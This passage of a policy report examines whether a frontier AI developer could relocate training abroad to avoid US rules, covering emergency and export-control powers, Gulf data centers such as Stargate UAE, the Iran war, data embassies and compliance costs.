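The emergency powers are less certain. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977 lets a president freeze property or block transactions in which a foreigner has an interest. The president must first declare an emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes wholly or largely from outside the United States. Redwood Research points out that courts have read the act broadly, and that nearly any relocation would involve a foreign bank, landlord or subsidiary. But a company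 that leaves because it dislikes American rules is hard to describe as a foreign threat, so the government would have to argue that the danger came from what foreign states might do with the model.

The Supreme Court ruled in February 2026 that IEEPA does not allow a president to impose tariffs. Redwood Research thinks this makes little difference, because a tariff is a tax, unlike a ban on transactions. That seems right, since IEEPA explicitly mentions blocking and prohibiting transactions.

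A bigger problem, which Redwood Research does not discuss, is that IEEPA protects the export of "informational materials" such as films, photographs and publications. In 2020 two federal courts blocked the Commerce Department's ban on TikTok partly for this reason. A developer could argue that model weights qualify too, though no court has decided this. The argument wouldn't protect chips, and it probably wouldn't protect bank transfers, so a president who lost in court could still make leaving very difficult.

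### Could a developer leave gradually?

A secret departure is implausible. Redwood Research notes that smugglers usually move chips in batches of a few thousand, whereas a frontier developer would have to move millions, along with hundreds or thousands of staff. Cloud companies, banks and shipping firms would also break the law if they helped with a move the government had prohibited.

A developer could leave openly and gradually, renting somewhat more foreign capacity each year while keeping its headquarters in San Francisco. Most of those steps would need no licence under the present rules. Redwood Research expects even a slow departure to provoke a substantial backlash from the government.

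So far, Washington has mostly encouraged American companies to build abroad. It exempted them from the new licence requirement in five countries and supports exports of American AI systems through a federal programme. CNAS, which favours strict controls on China, argues that the United States should export chips aggressively to allies because American AI companies need the extra data center capacity. These policies are meant to spread American technology, not to help developers escape regulation, but they would leave a developer with more foreign capacity to move into.

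The developer would find it hard to stop depending on the United States. Most large foreign clusters it could rent belong to American hyperscalers, which have to follow American orders. If it rented from a foreign owner instead, the US government could still threaten to cut chip makers off from American equipment and software if they supplied that owner. The owner's existing chips would keep working, but without new ones the cluster would soon fall behind the frontier.

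Sanctions would also make it hard for a company to pay salaries. Redwood Research expects a sanctioned company to lose its American investors and accounts, and expects every major international bank to refuse it as a customer in order to keep doing business in the United States. This would happen only if the government decided to treat the company almost as an enemy, which is a much larger step than refusing a licence.

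The control list no longer has an entry for model weights, so sending a model to an allied country is generally legal until the government orders otherwise. Redwood Research's claim that moving the intellectual property "would be illegal" therefore also needs qualifying. The government could issue such an order within a day, as the case of Anthropic showed.

The premise about dependence therefore holds for a company that wants to be beyond the US government's reach, but it is much weaker for one that is willing to stay American and only wants to do some training abroad.

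### Would allies go along with it?

Redwood Research argues that the United States would block a move even to a friendly country. The US government has pressured allies before, for example by threatening them over chip exports to China and by sanctioning companies that traded with Iran. In 2018 the EU forbade European companies to comply with the renewed American sanctions on Iran. Most of the large companies left Iran anyway because they had more to lose in the United States.

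Those cases concerned an adversary, however. If a frontier developer moved to the Netherlands, Washington would be asking the Dutch to turn away a company they badly wanted. The Netherlands would also have leverage, because the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. Redwood Research responds that the US government could keep sanctions narrow by prosecuting the developer's leaders and denying the company American cloud services, without punishing the host country.

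The November 2026 rule is stricter with host countries, at least over chips for China. The Commerce Department says it will watch for governments that tolerate evasion and consider import restrictions or new licence requirements against them. The United States could easily make a similar threat to a country that was courting American developers, but carrying it out would be damaging if that country were an ally that supplies part of the chip industry.

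People and ideas can leave more easily than companies. Former researchers from Meta and Google DeepMind founded Mistral, the leading French developer, which runs on American chips, and the US government has not objected. Redwood Research accepts that individuals could probably leave with their private money. But it thinks they couldn't catch up with the companies they had left, because what they remembered would not make up for losing the weights, code and compute.

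### Would Washington want to stop it?

American chip policy has repeatedly changed direction, which makes political will the hardest premise to assess. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security began judging applications to sell chips like Nvidia's H200 to China case by case, having previously presumed that it would refuse them (*Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, 2026). A government that allows sales of advanced chips to its main rival might not try hard to stop an American company from building a cluster in Norway.

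Redwood Research thinks a frontier developer's departure would be different from chip sales. Chip sales make money for American companies, and supporters can argue that they keep other countries dependent on American technology. A developer's departure would do neither. It would also be hard to reverse, while the government can stop chip sales at any time. Redwood Research adds that news of a departure would shock the public and make drastic measures much more popular.

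The government has since become stricter. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) describes the November rule as the first policy response to a scandal involving Nvidia's former chief executive. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed the bureau to issue it. That suggests officials well above the bureau now pay attention to where people use American chips.

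The order to Anthropic is stronger evidence for Redwood Research's argument. The administration was willing to shut down a leading company's best products over a single suspected flaw, despite the great harm to the company and its customers. But it withdrew the order within 18 days. A developer planning to leave would have to expect a similar reaction, though perhaps not a lasting one.

We can't infer much from any of this about a developer that quietly trains one model in Norway. Redwood Research's scenario is politically charged because a famous company leaves America. Renting a foreign cluster is ordinary business and might attract little attention. The government would be most likely to object if it had just passed strict rules on training and could see that the developer was avoiding them.

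### How the chip shortage adds to American leverage

Chip production became the tightest limit on how fast companies can add AI compute in 2026, according to CNAS. The head of TSMC said in late 2025 that demand for the company's most advanced production was about three times what it could supply. Its newest production lines have no free capacity until after 2028, and a new factory takes two to four years to build. TSMC reportedly turned down requests for more capacity from Nvidia and from Broadcom, which helps Google make its chips.

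The chip shortage makes it harder for a developer to abandon its American assets. A developer that left its chips behind could not simply buy another million, even if it had the money, because other companies have already reserved most of the supply under long contracts. If chips were plentiful, it could replace its American cluster in months.

The shortage also gives Washington a milder tool than a ban. To export H200s to China under the January 2026 policy, a company has to certify that the sale won't delay any American customer's order. Shipments of each product to China and Macau can't exceed half of what American customers receive. If BIS applied similar conditions to every foreign country, American sites would get new chips before clusters abroad. BIS has no such rule for allied countries today.

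This leverage is limited to new chips, so it has little effect on clusters that are already running, like Nusajaya. A shortage also makes developers more willing to use any capacity they can find, including abroad. The leverage may not last much longer, since TSMC's chief executive expects supply to catch up with demand in 2027, although one large memory-chip maker thinks its own shortage could continue until 2030.

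### Threats and invitations to relocate

AI companies have occasionally talked about leaving a place over its rules. In the best-known case, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in May 2023 that the company would try to comply with the EU's planned AI Act but would stop operating in Europe if it could not. Two days later he said that OpenAI had no plans to leave. The EU went on to pass binding rules for general-purpose models. OpenAI opened an office in Dublin and later signed the EU's Code of Practice.

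Altman was talking about withdrawing a product. OpenAI trained its models in the United States, so there was no European cluster to move, and American export controls were irrelevant to the threat.

OpenAI used a softer version of the argument in California. In August 2024 it wrote to Scott Wiener, a state senator, that his AI safety bill, SB 1047, could lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave the state. Wiener replied that the bill would apply to any company doing business in California, so moving its headquarters would not exempt it. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill the next month. He said he objected to its design, particularly its focus on the largest models, and a year later he signed another AI safety bill, SB 53.

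In September 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI executives had discussed leaving California if the state blocked their plan to restructure the company. OpenAI denied planning to leave. The state's attorney general let the restructuring proceed in October and announced that OpenAI had committed to staying. Altman said he had told the attorney general that OpenAI would not threaten to leave if the state sued it.

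Redwood Research concludes that developers can no longer use the threat of relocation as leverage, but its reasoning applies only to leaving the United States. A company that moves from San Francisco to Austin exports nothing, so the president has no reason to stop it. Developers can therefore still threaten to leave a state, though the threat loses its force if legislators recognize, as Wiener did, that the company would remain subject to the state's law.

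The clearest invitation from abroad came from Austrian politicians, who proposed giving Anthropic a new home. Anthropic has kept its headquarters in San Francisco. A move to Vienna might not have helped, because the American order that had cut off its foreign users could also have covered models running there.

### How China treated Manus

China has gone further than the United States to keep an AI company from leaving. Manus, which makes an AI agent for tasks such as research and coding, began in China under a parent company called Butterfly Effect. In mid-2025 it moved its headquarters to Singapore and cut most of its staff in China. At the end of December, Meta announced it would buy the company, reportedly for more than $2 billion.

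The Chinese government had allowed the move to Singapore but intervened in the sale. In January 2026 the Ministry of Commerce said it would examine whether the deal complied with China's rules on technology exports and foreign investment. In March the authorities reportedly barred two of the founders from leaving the country. In April China's main economic planning agency prohibited the acquisition and told the parties to withdraw from it.

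A foreign headquarters therefore gave Manus little protection while its founders could still be found in China and the Chinese government could claim that the technology originated there. The US government has comparable powers over technology and investment, but it would find it much harder to stop an executive who had not been charged with a crime from leaving the country, because American citizens have a constitutional right to travel abroad. Courts do allow some restrictions on that right for national security.

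Another reason Manus is a weak guide to frontier training is that it built its agent on other companies' models, including Anthropic's Claude, so it had no large cluster to move. China's controls applied to people, technology and a sale, whereas the American controls that matter most to a frontier developer apply to chips.

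## Do the Gulf data centers offer a way out?

Abu Dhabi may soon have enough AI chips for a very large training run. OpenAI expects to use them and needs no US licence to add more. But the US government decides who may receive chips there, and it can change those decisions. Its published terms are mostly about China, security and investment, and none of them governs how a developer trains a model.

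### The agreements of May 2025

When President Trump toured the Gulf in May 2025, American technology companies announced a series of deals there. The largest was for an AI campus in Abu Dhabi with 5 gigawatts of power, about four times what Colossus 2 has today. G42, an Emirati AI company, would build it, and several American companies would help run it. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser and a brother of its president, controls G42.

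The campus's computing power was for American hyperscalers and "approved cloud service providers", according to the terms in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). The two governments also promised stricter checks on customers. The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026) reports that the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in American data centers in return for advanced chips.

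A week later, OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* announced a 1-gigawatt cluster as the first part of the campus. OpenAI's partners were G42, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and the Japanese investor SoftBank. They expected the first 200 megawatts in 2026.

Saudi Arabia made its own deals through Humain, a company its sovereign wealth fund set up that month. Computer Weekly reported that Nvidia agreed to ship 18,000 chips as the first stage of a plan for several hundred thousand over five years.

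The companies announced these deals before they had permission to export the chips. The Trump administration had just dropped the AI Diffusion Rule, but older rules still required a licence to export them to either country, as Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) explains. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved exports of up to 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips each to G42 and Humain, with security and reporting requirements. It had reportedly pressed the UAE beforehand to fulfil its investment pledges.

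If these were B300s, each company's allowance came to about 88,000 H100e. That is slightly more than it would take to repeat Grok 4's training run in 100 days using 8-bit arithmetic, but only about a third of what the first phase of Stargate UAE needs. It is also far less than the companies had wanted. G42 had sought 100,000 chips a year, and Humain had advertised 600,000 over three years. By July 2026, according to Just Security, only a "first batch" of unknown size had reached G42.

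### What the July 2026 rule changed

A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 10 July 2026 moved the UAE out of the groups for countries that raise missile and chemical weapons concerns and into group A:5, which consists mostly of close American allies.

Given how BIS was enforcing the licence requirement at the time, the UAE's change of group alone would have allowed chip exports of any size to the country. The Federal Register text prevents this by keeping the licence requirement specifically for the UAE and exempting a list of approved recipients.

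| Recipient in the UAE | Licence for advanced chips? | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | No | Excludes state-owned companies, contractors and grantees |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and X.AI, with their subsidiaries | No | No expiry date |
| G42 and its subsidiary Core42 | No | Exemption ends on 6 April 2027 unless BIS acts |
| MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company | Yes | BIS intends to review applications favourably |
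| Everyone else, including Anthropic and CoreWeave | Yes | May apply to join the list |

G42 and Core42 must become American companies by the April deadline or apply for new approval. The rule does not define "American company". According to Just Security, Emirati officials have promised that American investors will own most of G42.

An application to join the list goes to the Commerce Secretary, who has 30 days to decide after consulting the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser. A rejected company can still apply for an ordinary licence.

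Anthropic is the only one of the five leading American developers not on the list, and the rule gives no reason. Khazna, the G42 company developing Stargate UAE, is also missing, but that may not matter if it owns only the buildings. Epoch AI thinks G42 probably owns the chips.

An unlisted developer might still be able to train in Abu Dhabi. The exemption applies when the final recipient and all end users of the chips are approved, and the export rules define an end user as the person abroad who receives and ultimately uses the goods. That describes the owner of a server better than a customer who connects to it over the internet. The rule does not address this case directly, but Anthropic could probably rent chips there from Amazon or Google without a licence, if either had enough to spare.

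As with the exemption for Malaysia and Indonesia, OpenAI would probably lose its place on the list if it moved its headquarters abroad, because it is there as a "U.S.-headquartered" company.

### Saudi Arabia and Qatar

No other Gulf state has an arrangement like the UAE's. Saudi Arabia still needs licences, and Humain is trying to change that partly by bringing in outside investors. Mohammed Soliman of the advisory firm McLarty Associates thinks both Humain and G42 hope to keep their access to chips through American capital, and possibly American majority ownership (quoted in Hancock, 2026, *Saudi AI giant races to fund data center expansion*).

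Qatar is further behind. Its companies also signed deals during Trump's visit, but the export rules had long grouped Qatar with Saudi Arabia as a missile concern, and the July rule changed nothing for either. Just Security predicts that Israel, Saudi Arabia and the other Gulf states will ask for the same treatment as the UAE, and argues that Washington probably can't keep favouring one country.

A developer looking for a Gulf host would therefore find the UAE easiest. In Saudi Arabia, each large purchase would need a licence, which the US government could refuse or delay without changing any rule.

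### The sites themselves

Stargate UAE is the only Gulf project near frontier size. Workers began clearing land in June 2025, and two buildings were partly complete by that November. Together, the two would have 200 megawatts of power and cost $7.6 billion. Epoch AI expects the site to open with 253,000 H100 equivalents, which would fill both buildings. The two million expected in early 2028 would need the full gigawatt.

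The opening date has slipped a little. Khaldoon Al Mubarak, who runs the Emirati state investor Mubadala, promised the first phase for the third quarter of 2026, according to The National's *Stargate UAE's first phase to be completed in third quarter of 2026* (2025). By June 2026 the target had moved to the end of the year, as TradeArabia's *Largest AI campus outside of US to open in Abu Dhabi* (2026) reports. Epoch AI's estimate of 1 December is based on satellite images more than a year old and on the progress of a similar data center in Ajman, another emirate. Apparently nobody had announced an opening by early December.

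Humain plans to expand beyond its current projects, to 1.9 GW by 2030 and over 6 GW by 2034. Hancock reports that Saudi Arabia's data centers of all kinds had a total capacity of 467 MW in early 2026.

| Project | Size | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Stargate UAE, first phase | 200 MW | Under construction, due December 2026 |
| Stargate UAE, complete | 1 GW | Projected for January 2028 |
| Rest of the UAE campus | 4 GW | Plans under revision |
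| Humain and Nvidia expansion | Up to 84 MW | First chips planned for the end of 2026 |
| Oxagon, on the Saudi Red Sea coast | 100 MW of a planned 1.5 GW | Construction began by September 2026 |
| Al-Saad, Riyadh | 100 MW, with an option for 200 MW | Out to tender in October 2026 |

MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026) and *Humain tenders 100MW Riyadh AI data centre* (2026) report the two construction projects. Humain estimates about 27,000 chips for the Nvidia expansion, according to EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026). If they were all Blackwell Ultra chips, this would be about 68,000 H100e. The newer Vera Rubin chips that Humain plans to add in 2027 would raise the figure, but the project would still be much smaller than Stargate UAE's first phase.

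Saudi Arabia is building the power supply for a frontier cluster well before it has the chips. In November 2026, Humain signed loans worth $667 million with the kingdom's infrastructure fund, as Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026) reports. According to Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026), up to $293 million is for chips for about 25 megawatts, while up to $373 million is for substations and power lines that could eventually supply 1 gigawatt.

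### Training or deployment?

The backers of Stargate UAE have mostly described it as a place to run models. In its announcement, the Commerce Department stressed fast services for the nearly half of the world's population that lives within 3,200 km of the UAE. Gulf Business' *Stargate UAE* lists "low-latency inferencing" (answering users quickly) among the project's aims. Training does not need to happen near users, so these descriptions point to deployment.

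OpenAI's announcement is more ambiguous. It also presents Stargate as a plan to build "frontier-scale compute capacity around the world", without excluding training.

The Saudi projects have vaguer purposes. Humain has set aside 50 of the 84 megawatts in its Nvidia expansion for an unnamed American customer (The National, *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan*, 2026). Saudi officials were already emphasising applications over training before the war, according to Just Security, and most of the region's newer deals are for using existing models in industries such as banking and oil.

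The stated purposes aren't binding, though, and the chips can do either job. The first phase of Stargate UAE could complete the worked example of 10²⁷ operations in about 66 days in 8-bit arithmetic, or 130 days in 16-bit. The full one-gigawatt site could finish a run of 5×10²⁷ operations, the trend estimate for today's frontier runs, in about 40 days in 8-bit. But if frontier runs keep growing fivefold a year, one in early 2028 would occupy the whole site for about seven months.

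By the earlier rough estimate, even the completed site would hold less than 60% of the compute that OpenAI's R&D uses today. OpenAI could move a final training run to Abu Dhabi, but not all of its R&D.

### The effects of the Iran war

The war that began in February 2026 has made the Gulf a much riskier place to train AI. After the United States and Israel struck Iran, Iran fired missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces. In March the attacks damaged two Amazon data centers in the UAE and one in Bahrain. Just Security reports that missiles hit Amazon's sites in Bahrain again in July, after a ceasefire collapsed. Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September.

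In April, Iran's armed forces published a video that named Stargate UAE as a possible target and included a map of its supposed location. Two people familiar with the project told Reuters the map was accurate, according to The Straits Times. The site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and has come under attack.

The UAE is revising the plan for the 5-gigawatt campus. The first phase should go ahead at the current site, with some added protection. The other 4 gigawatts will probably be spread across several sites around the country. Officials are considering underground buildings, blast-resistant concrete, missile interceptors and electronic jamming, and they may put the most sensitive data inside mountains. G42 says only that work is progressing as planned and that it keeps the details under review.

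Spreading the data centers across the UAE wouldn't prevent a large training run, because fibre can link sites farther apart than any two places in the country. But separate sites would need more backup power and air defences, which could delay the project.

Delay matters because speed was one of the Gulf's main attractions. In a model by two of the contributors to Just Security, connecting a 100-megawatt data center in the UAE took an average of 22 months before the war, slightly less than in the United States. They then assume a six-month delay, a 10% rise in construction costs excluding computing equipment, and annual war insurance at 0.5% of the capital cost. Under those assumptions, a data center in the UAE would probably earn less than an American one.

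The insurance figure is an assumption, not a quoted price. It would be about $38 million a year for the first phase of Stargate UAE and about $190 million for the full gigawatt, which OpenAI and its partners could afford. A long outage would be much worse, and some of Amazon's servers were offline for months. A developer can save copies of its weights during training and resume from the latest one, but it needs another cluster to do so. A developer that had another cluster of the right size would have less reason to train in Abu Dhabi.

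The war may also make it harder to recruit engineers. Just Security cites an estimate that only about 15% of the UAE's AI specialists were educated there, compared with nearly 70% in the United States. Foreign specialists can leave quickly if they feel unsafe. A developer could direct much of the work from California if it moved only its final training run, but to base its research staff in Abu Dhabi, it would have to persuade them to live within range of Iranian missiles.

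Still, the companies have not given up on the region. Satellite images in July suggested construction of Stargate UAE was continuing, and Humain says its timetable is unchanged. In November, *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* (Lee, 2026) reported several new agreements between OpenAI and Emirati bodies.

### Whose law governs a Gulf cluster?

Suppose Congress required a licence for every very large training run on American soil, and OpenAI moved its next run to Abu Dhabi to avoid the requirement. The July rule would not prevent the move, because OpenAI is on the approved list and the rule puts no conditions on what an approved company trains. If the chips were already in Abu Dhabi, OpenAI would not need the exemption.

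The US government would have to use some other power. It could write the licensing law to cover American companies wherever they train, or restrict the finished model, as it did with Anthropic's models in June 2026. BIS could also remove OpenAI from the list, though this would mainly affect new chips. None of these measures is in force against OpenAI today.

American ownership gives Washington a more direct way to intervene. Gulf Business reports that OpenAI and Oracle will operate Stargate UAE, and both have to obey American orders. G42 probably owns the chips, so it could in theory keep the site running if the two American companies withdrew. If G42 becomes an American company, it will be less able to do so, because Washington could then give orders to the owner as well as the operators and the user.

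Emirati law governs the land, the buildings, the power supply and anyone working on the site. In 2025 the UAE had a data protection law and a set of non-binding AI principles, but no general AI statute. The UAE would therefore have lighter rules than the United States if the US adopted strict rules on training.

In Abu Dhabi, written law may matter less than a developer's relationship with the government. Sheikh Tahnoun controls the company that builds the campus and also chairs the emirate's council on AI and advanced technology. Because the data center's owner and the authorities are close to being the same people, a developer in dispute with the owner may not be able to appeal to the authorities as it might in Malaysia.

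### Data embassies

A host country can also agree to put a data center under another country's legal jurisdiction. Reed Smith's *A new framework for data embassies* calls such a data center a data embassy. Estonia set up the first one in Luxembourg in 2017 so that copies of its government's data would survive an attack on Estonia without coming under Luxembourg's control.

Saudi Arabia has proposed something similar on a commercial scale. On 14 April 2025 its communications regulator published a draft Global AI Hub Law with three types of hub, according to Clyde & Co's *Saudi Arabia releases a draft Global AI Hub Law redefining digital jurisdiction* (2025). DGA Group's *Saudi Arabia introduces a draft Global AI Hub Law* (2025) describes the first type, a "private hub", as one with a foreign state as its sole operator. The other two would let companies run data centers or store customers'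 data under the law of an approved foreign state.

The law has not progressed far since the consultation closed in May 2025. The government still had not published a final text that December, according to Introl's *Saudi Arabia Pioneers Data Embassies as First G20 Nation*, a blog post from a data center contractor. Across Africa News' *The Data Sovereignty Paradox* (2026) described the draft as still under review in June 2026. There seem to be no later reports of its adoption. A final text would take effect only 60 days after official publication.

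The law might make BIS more willing to grant a licence for restricted chips, but it would not remove the need for one. The American licence requirement depends on where the chips physically go and who receives them, and a hub in Riyadh is still in Saudi Arabia. Computer Weekly reported in May 2025 that some commentators hoped the law would help Saudi Arabia get the chips because foreign law would protect the systems, but this argument is legally doubtful.

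A data embassy would also do little for a developer that wanted to escape American rules. If the United States were the guest country, American law would apply inside the hub by agreement. If the guest were another country, the developer would need approval from both that country and Saudi Arabia, and BIS would still have to approve the export of its chips. The laws that govern a model where its customers use it would still apply.

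Copyright may be the exception, because it depends on where copying takes place. Japan and Singapore both have permissive rules on copying works for computer analysis. A developer might want a Saudi hub under Japanese or Singaporean law so that it could copy works there under the same rules. It is unclear whether the draft's choice of law would cover copyright, and the developer could do its copying in Japan instead.

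### Does the United States gain or lose control?

Supporters can argue that the deals extend American jurisdiction into a region that might otherwise have bought Chinese hardware. American companies will operate and use the main site. The Emirati owner has nine months to become American or ask for new permission, and it appears to be taking the deadline seriously. Hancock reports that G42 has held preliminary talks about selling a majority stake to American companies and wants to secure its access to chips beyond 2027. On this view, a developer training in Abu Dhabi would be almost as exposed to American orders as one training in Texas.

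Just Security takes nearly the opposite view, arguing that the July rule gave up control over compute and got very little in return, because G42 can now buy millions of chips without the security conditions that came with the earlier licences. The UAE made no visible new commitments on security or on its relations with China. The article also warns that the US government will find it harder to protect model weights from theft and to stop Chinese companies from using the data centers remotely.

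Parts of that criticism now look too strong. Millions of chips would take years to arrive, and G42's exemption runs only until April. The November 2026 rule on data centers that serve Chinese companies probably also restored some of the lost control over remote access, because the July rule left separate restrictions on end users in place.

The criticism is stronger for chips that have already arrived. If G42 buys as many as it can before April, it will keep them whatever happens to its status. The US government could punish G42 or deny it more chips, but it could not switch off the ones in Abu Dhabi. The first phase alone would give G42 enough chips to train a model larger than any whose training compute is publicly known.

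Owning the chips doesn't make G42 a frontier developer. The UAE trains its own models, but Falcon 180B, the best known of the large ones, took about 4×10²⁴ operations in 2023, less than 1% of what Grok 4 took two years later. Just Security itself notes that G42 lacks the staff and capacity of the American hyperscalers. Training outside American control would more plausibly happen if a developer fell out with the US government, moved some of its staff to Abu Dhabi and used the chips already there. The developer would then depend on the UAE's willingness to defy the United States, which supplies the UAE's chips and helps defend it.

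Even without a break like that, the Gulf states have influence through their money. Emirati and other regional funds have reportedly discussed joining a financing round for OpenAI worth $20–30 billion. Humain plans a venture fund of at least $10 billion, and its chief executive says it will invest only in companies that agree to do some of their computing in Saudi Arabia or employ people there. Deals like these could bring training to the Gulf even if no developer wanted to avoid a rule. A developer with a large cluster there could then threaten more credibly to use it if American rules became strict.

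American politics could also undo the arrangement. Just Security reports that Sheikh Tahnoun bought a half-billion-dollar stake in a cryptocurrency venture of the Trump and Witkoff families before the November 2025 approvals. It predicted closer scrutiny if Congress changed hands in the midterm elections, which the Democrats won in November 2026. A later administration could take G42 off the list or keep it there on stricter conditions.

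G42's status in April 2027 should show which view is closer to the truth. If American investors take real control of the company, the largest cluster in the Gulf will be firmly subject to US law. If they take only a nominal majority, or BIS renews the exemption without a change of ownership, the UAE will have obtained the chips and kept most of the control.

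## Is moving worth the cost?

Moving is worthwhile for a developer if the rules it escapes would cost it more than the move. Today's frontier AI laws mostly require tests, reports and published plans, which cost very little compared with a cluster. By a rough calculation, opening a foreign site five weeks later than an American one would cancel out twelve years of savings from avoiding these requirements. But a law that kept chips idle or banned a training run could easily make the move worthwhile.

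### What a data center is worth in ten countries

The most detailed public estimate of location costs is a financial model that Phillips-Robins and colleagues built for the Carnegie Endowment in June 2026. It estimates what a new 100-megawatt AI data center would be worth to its owner in Australia, Canada, Finland, France, Germany, India, South Korea, the UAE, the UK and the United States. The calculation works like this:

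1. Estimate the cost of the chips, buildings, cooling and power equipment, then the yearly bills for electricity, staff, maintenance and tax.
2. Estimate the income from renting out the chips. The price starts at $10 an hour for each Nvidia GB200 and falls as newer chips arrive. Customers use the chips 70% of the time.
3. Discount future income and costs by about 6% a year, because money that arrives later is worth less.
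4. Add up twelve years of these sums, plus an estimate of what the business would be worth at the end.

An American site is worth roughly $10 billion. Opening a year late would lower that value by about $550 million, or 5.5%, more than a doubling of electricity prices would.

| Change to the American site | Loss of lifetime value |
|---|---|
| Opens 18 months late | $877 million |
| Opens a year late | $543 million |
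| Electricity price doubles | $441 million |
| Opens six months late | $353 million |
| Loses typical state tax incentives | $338 million |
| Opens three months late | $178 million |
| 20% tariff on servers, with buyers paying 60% of it | $172 million |

Delay costs so much because a full site earns nearly $200 million a month at first. Electricity takes less than 5% of revenue in the model's standard case. Chips and other computing equipment make up about 80% of the upfront cost, according to a Bank of America estimate that Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite. This equipment costs about the same everywhere, so cheap land and labour make little difference.

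The model has important limits. It relies mostly on public data, assumes that a data center earns the same revenue in every country, and depends heavily on guesses about future chip prices. The 100-megawatt site it models is also too small for today's largest training runs, though the results should be similar for a 1-gigawatt site because most costs rise in proportion to size.

The model's biggest limitation for studying relocation is that it measures a data center's value as a business that rents out chips. A developer racing to finish an AI model may lose more from a delay than the data center's owner does, since a better AI model brings in customers and helps the developer build the next one.

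### How long it takes to build

The Carnegie estimates cover the time from project approval to the first working chips. They leave out the earlier search for land and permits, and the additional year or so it takes to fill the site with chips.

| Country | Months from approval to first operation |
|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 22 |
| United States | 24 |
| United Kingdom | 34 |
| South Korea | 40 |
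| Germany | 42 |

Phillips-Robins and colleagues have only moderate-to-low confidence in the figures for countries other than the United States. The Emirati figure is based largely on Epoch AI's projection for Stargate UAE, which had not opened when they wrote. The American figure applies to places like Texas, where companies are building, and would be too optimistic for California.

Before the Iran war, a data center in the UAE was worth 3.5% more than one in the United States, which ranked second. Germany ranked last. The ranking changes easily. An extra year's delay would drop the United States to fifth, behind the UAE, Finland, Canada and India. The ranking also leaves out the long tax holiday India has announced for foreign data center operators. The holiday could save an eligible site more than half a billion dollars and might lift India above the United States, although American companies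 would still owe US tax on their worldwide profits.

The war probably removed the UAE's advantage. In the short-war scenario, with a six-month delay and higher building and insurance costs, an Emirati site is worth 1.7% less than an American one. In the prolonged-war scenario, the delay lasts a year, construction other than computing equipment costs 20% more, and insurance costs 1% of the capital cost each year. The UAE then falls to sixth place, 7.8% behind the United States.

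Even the second scenario may be too optimistic. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite an estimate that war insurance in the Gulf rose to $5 million for $100 million of cover, five times the rate they assume for a prolonged war. An owner could insure only part of a site, but would then bear the rest of the risk itself.

### Why clusters stay in the United States anyway

Differences of a few percent between locations can't explain why about 72% of the world's AI compute is in one country. If location costs were all that mattered, companies would have spread their clusters across the UAE, Finland, Canada and Texas. A 5% rise in revenue adds about 8.5% to a data center's value, more than twice the UAE's pre-war advantage. An owner should therefore accept a somewhat worse location to get better customers.

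Customers do little to explain where companies train models, though, because a training cluster doesn't need to be near the people who use the finished model. Capital explains more, since America's biggest technology companies planned to spend some $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026, much of it from their own profits. But these companies also build abroad, so their wealth explains the clusters' ownership better than their location.

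The speed of the best American projects is probably a stronger reason. The Stargate site in Abilene got its permit for gas turbines in 11 days and switched on its first 147 megawatts within about 13 months. New Carlisle had nearly 500 megawatts running within 18 months. Both beat the Emirati average of 22 months, which is partly a forecast. A developer choosing between expanding at Abilene and building at an untried foreign site would see a much larger gap than the national averages suggest.

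Companies that already have land, power and trained crews can also add buildings faster than a newcomer can start. Chips are scarce, which gives an advantage to sites that will be ready on time, and American companies have reserved much of the supply. A foreign site is another place where someone might steal the model weights, and it may be hard to persuade engineers to move to the Gulf. These advantages of staying do not depend on AI law, so a modest increase in regulation would not remove them.

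### What the frontier rules cost to follow

Published estimates are few and mostly old. The most useful is The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023), which priced the European Parliament's draft rules for general-purpose models. For a model trained with 10²⁶ operations, it estimated the following extra costs:

- €644,000 for internal testing, by five additional staff working for a little over five months on San Francisco salaries.
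- €410,000 for outside evaluators.
- €360,000 for technical documentation and a quality management system.

That adds up to about €1.4 million, or 0.07% of the nearly €2 billion cost of building such a model. The Future Society was arguing for stricter rules, so it had a reason to show that they would cost little. Its estimate was also based on a draft of the Act, which differs from the final Act and its Code of Practice. The Code gives no figure and, according to *How to Comply With the EU's AI Act*, refers to cost only in calling for "significant investment of time and resources" in managing systemic risk.

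Some published percentages are much higher. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) cites estimates that the Act could cost as much as €400,000 for some systems and models, or add 17% to development costs. Seventeen percent of a €2 billion project would be €340 million, which is hard to reconcile with €400,000. The percentage seems to come from earlier work on ordinary "high-risk" systems, such as hiring software, that cost a few hundred thousand euros or less to build. Writing a risk report would take only a tiny share of a frontier developer's much larger budget.

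The nearest official estimate for American rules covers a reporting requirement that the Biden administration proposed for frontier developers and owners of very large clusters. Rinehart (2025), in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, reports that the Commerce Department expected compliance to take 5,000 hours a year across at most 15 companies, or about 333 hours each. Industry groups called this far too low. The highest outside estimate Rinehart cites, from the head of a cryptocurrency payments company, was $815,500 a year per company.

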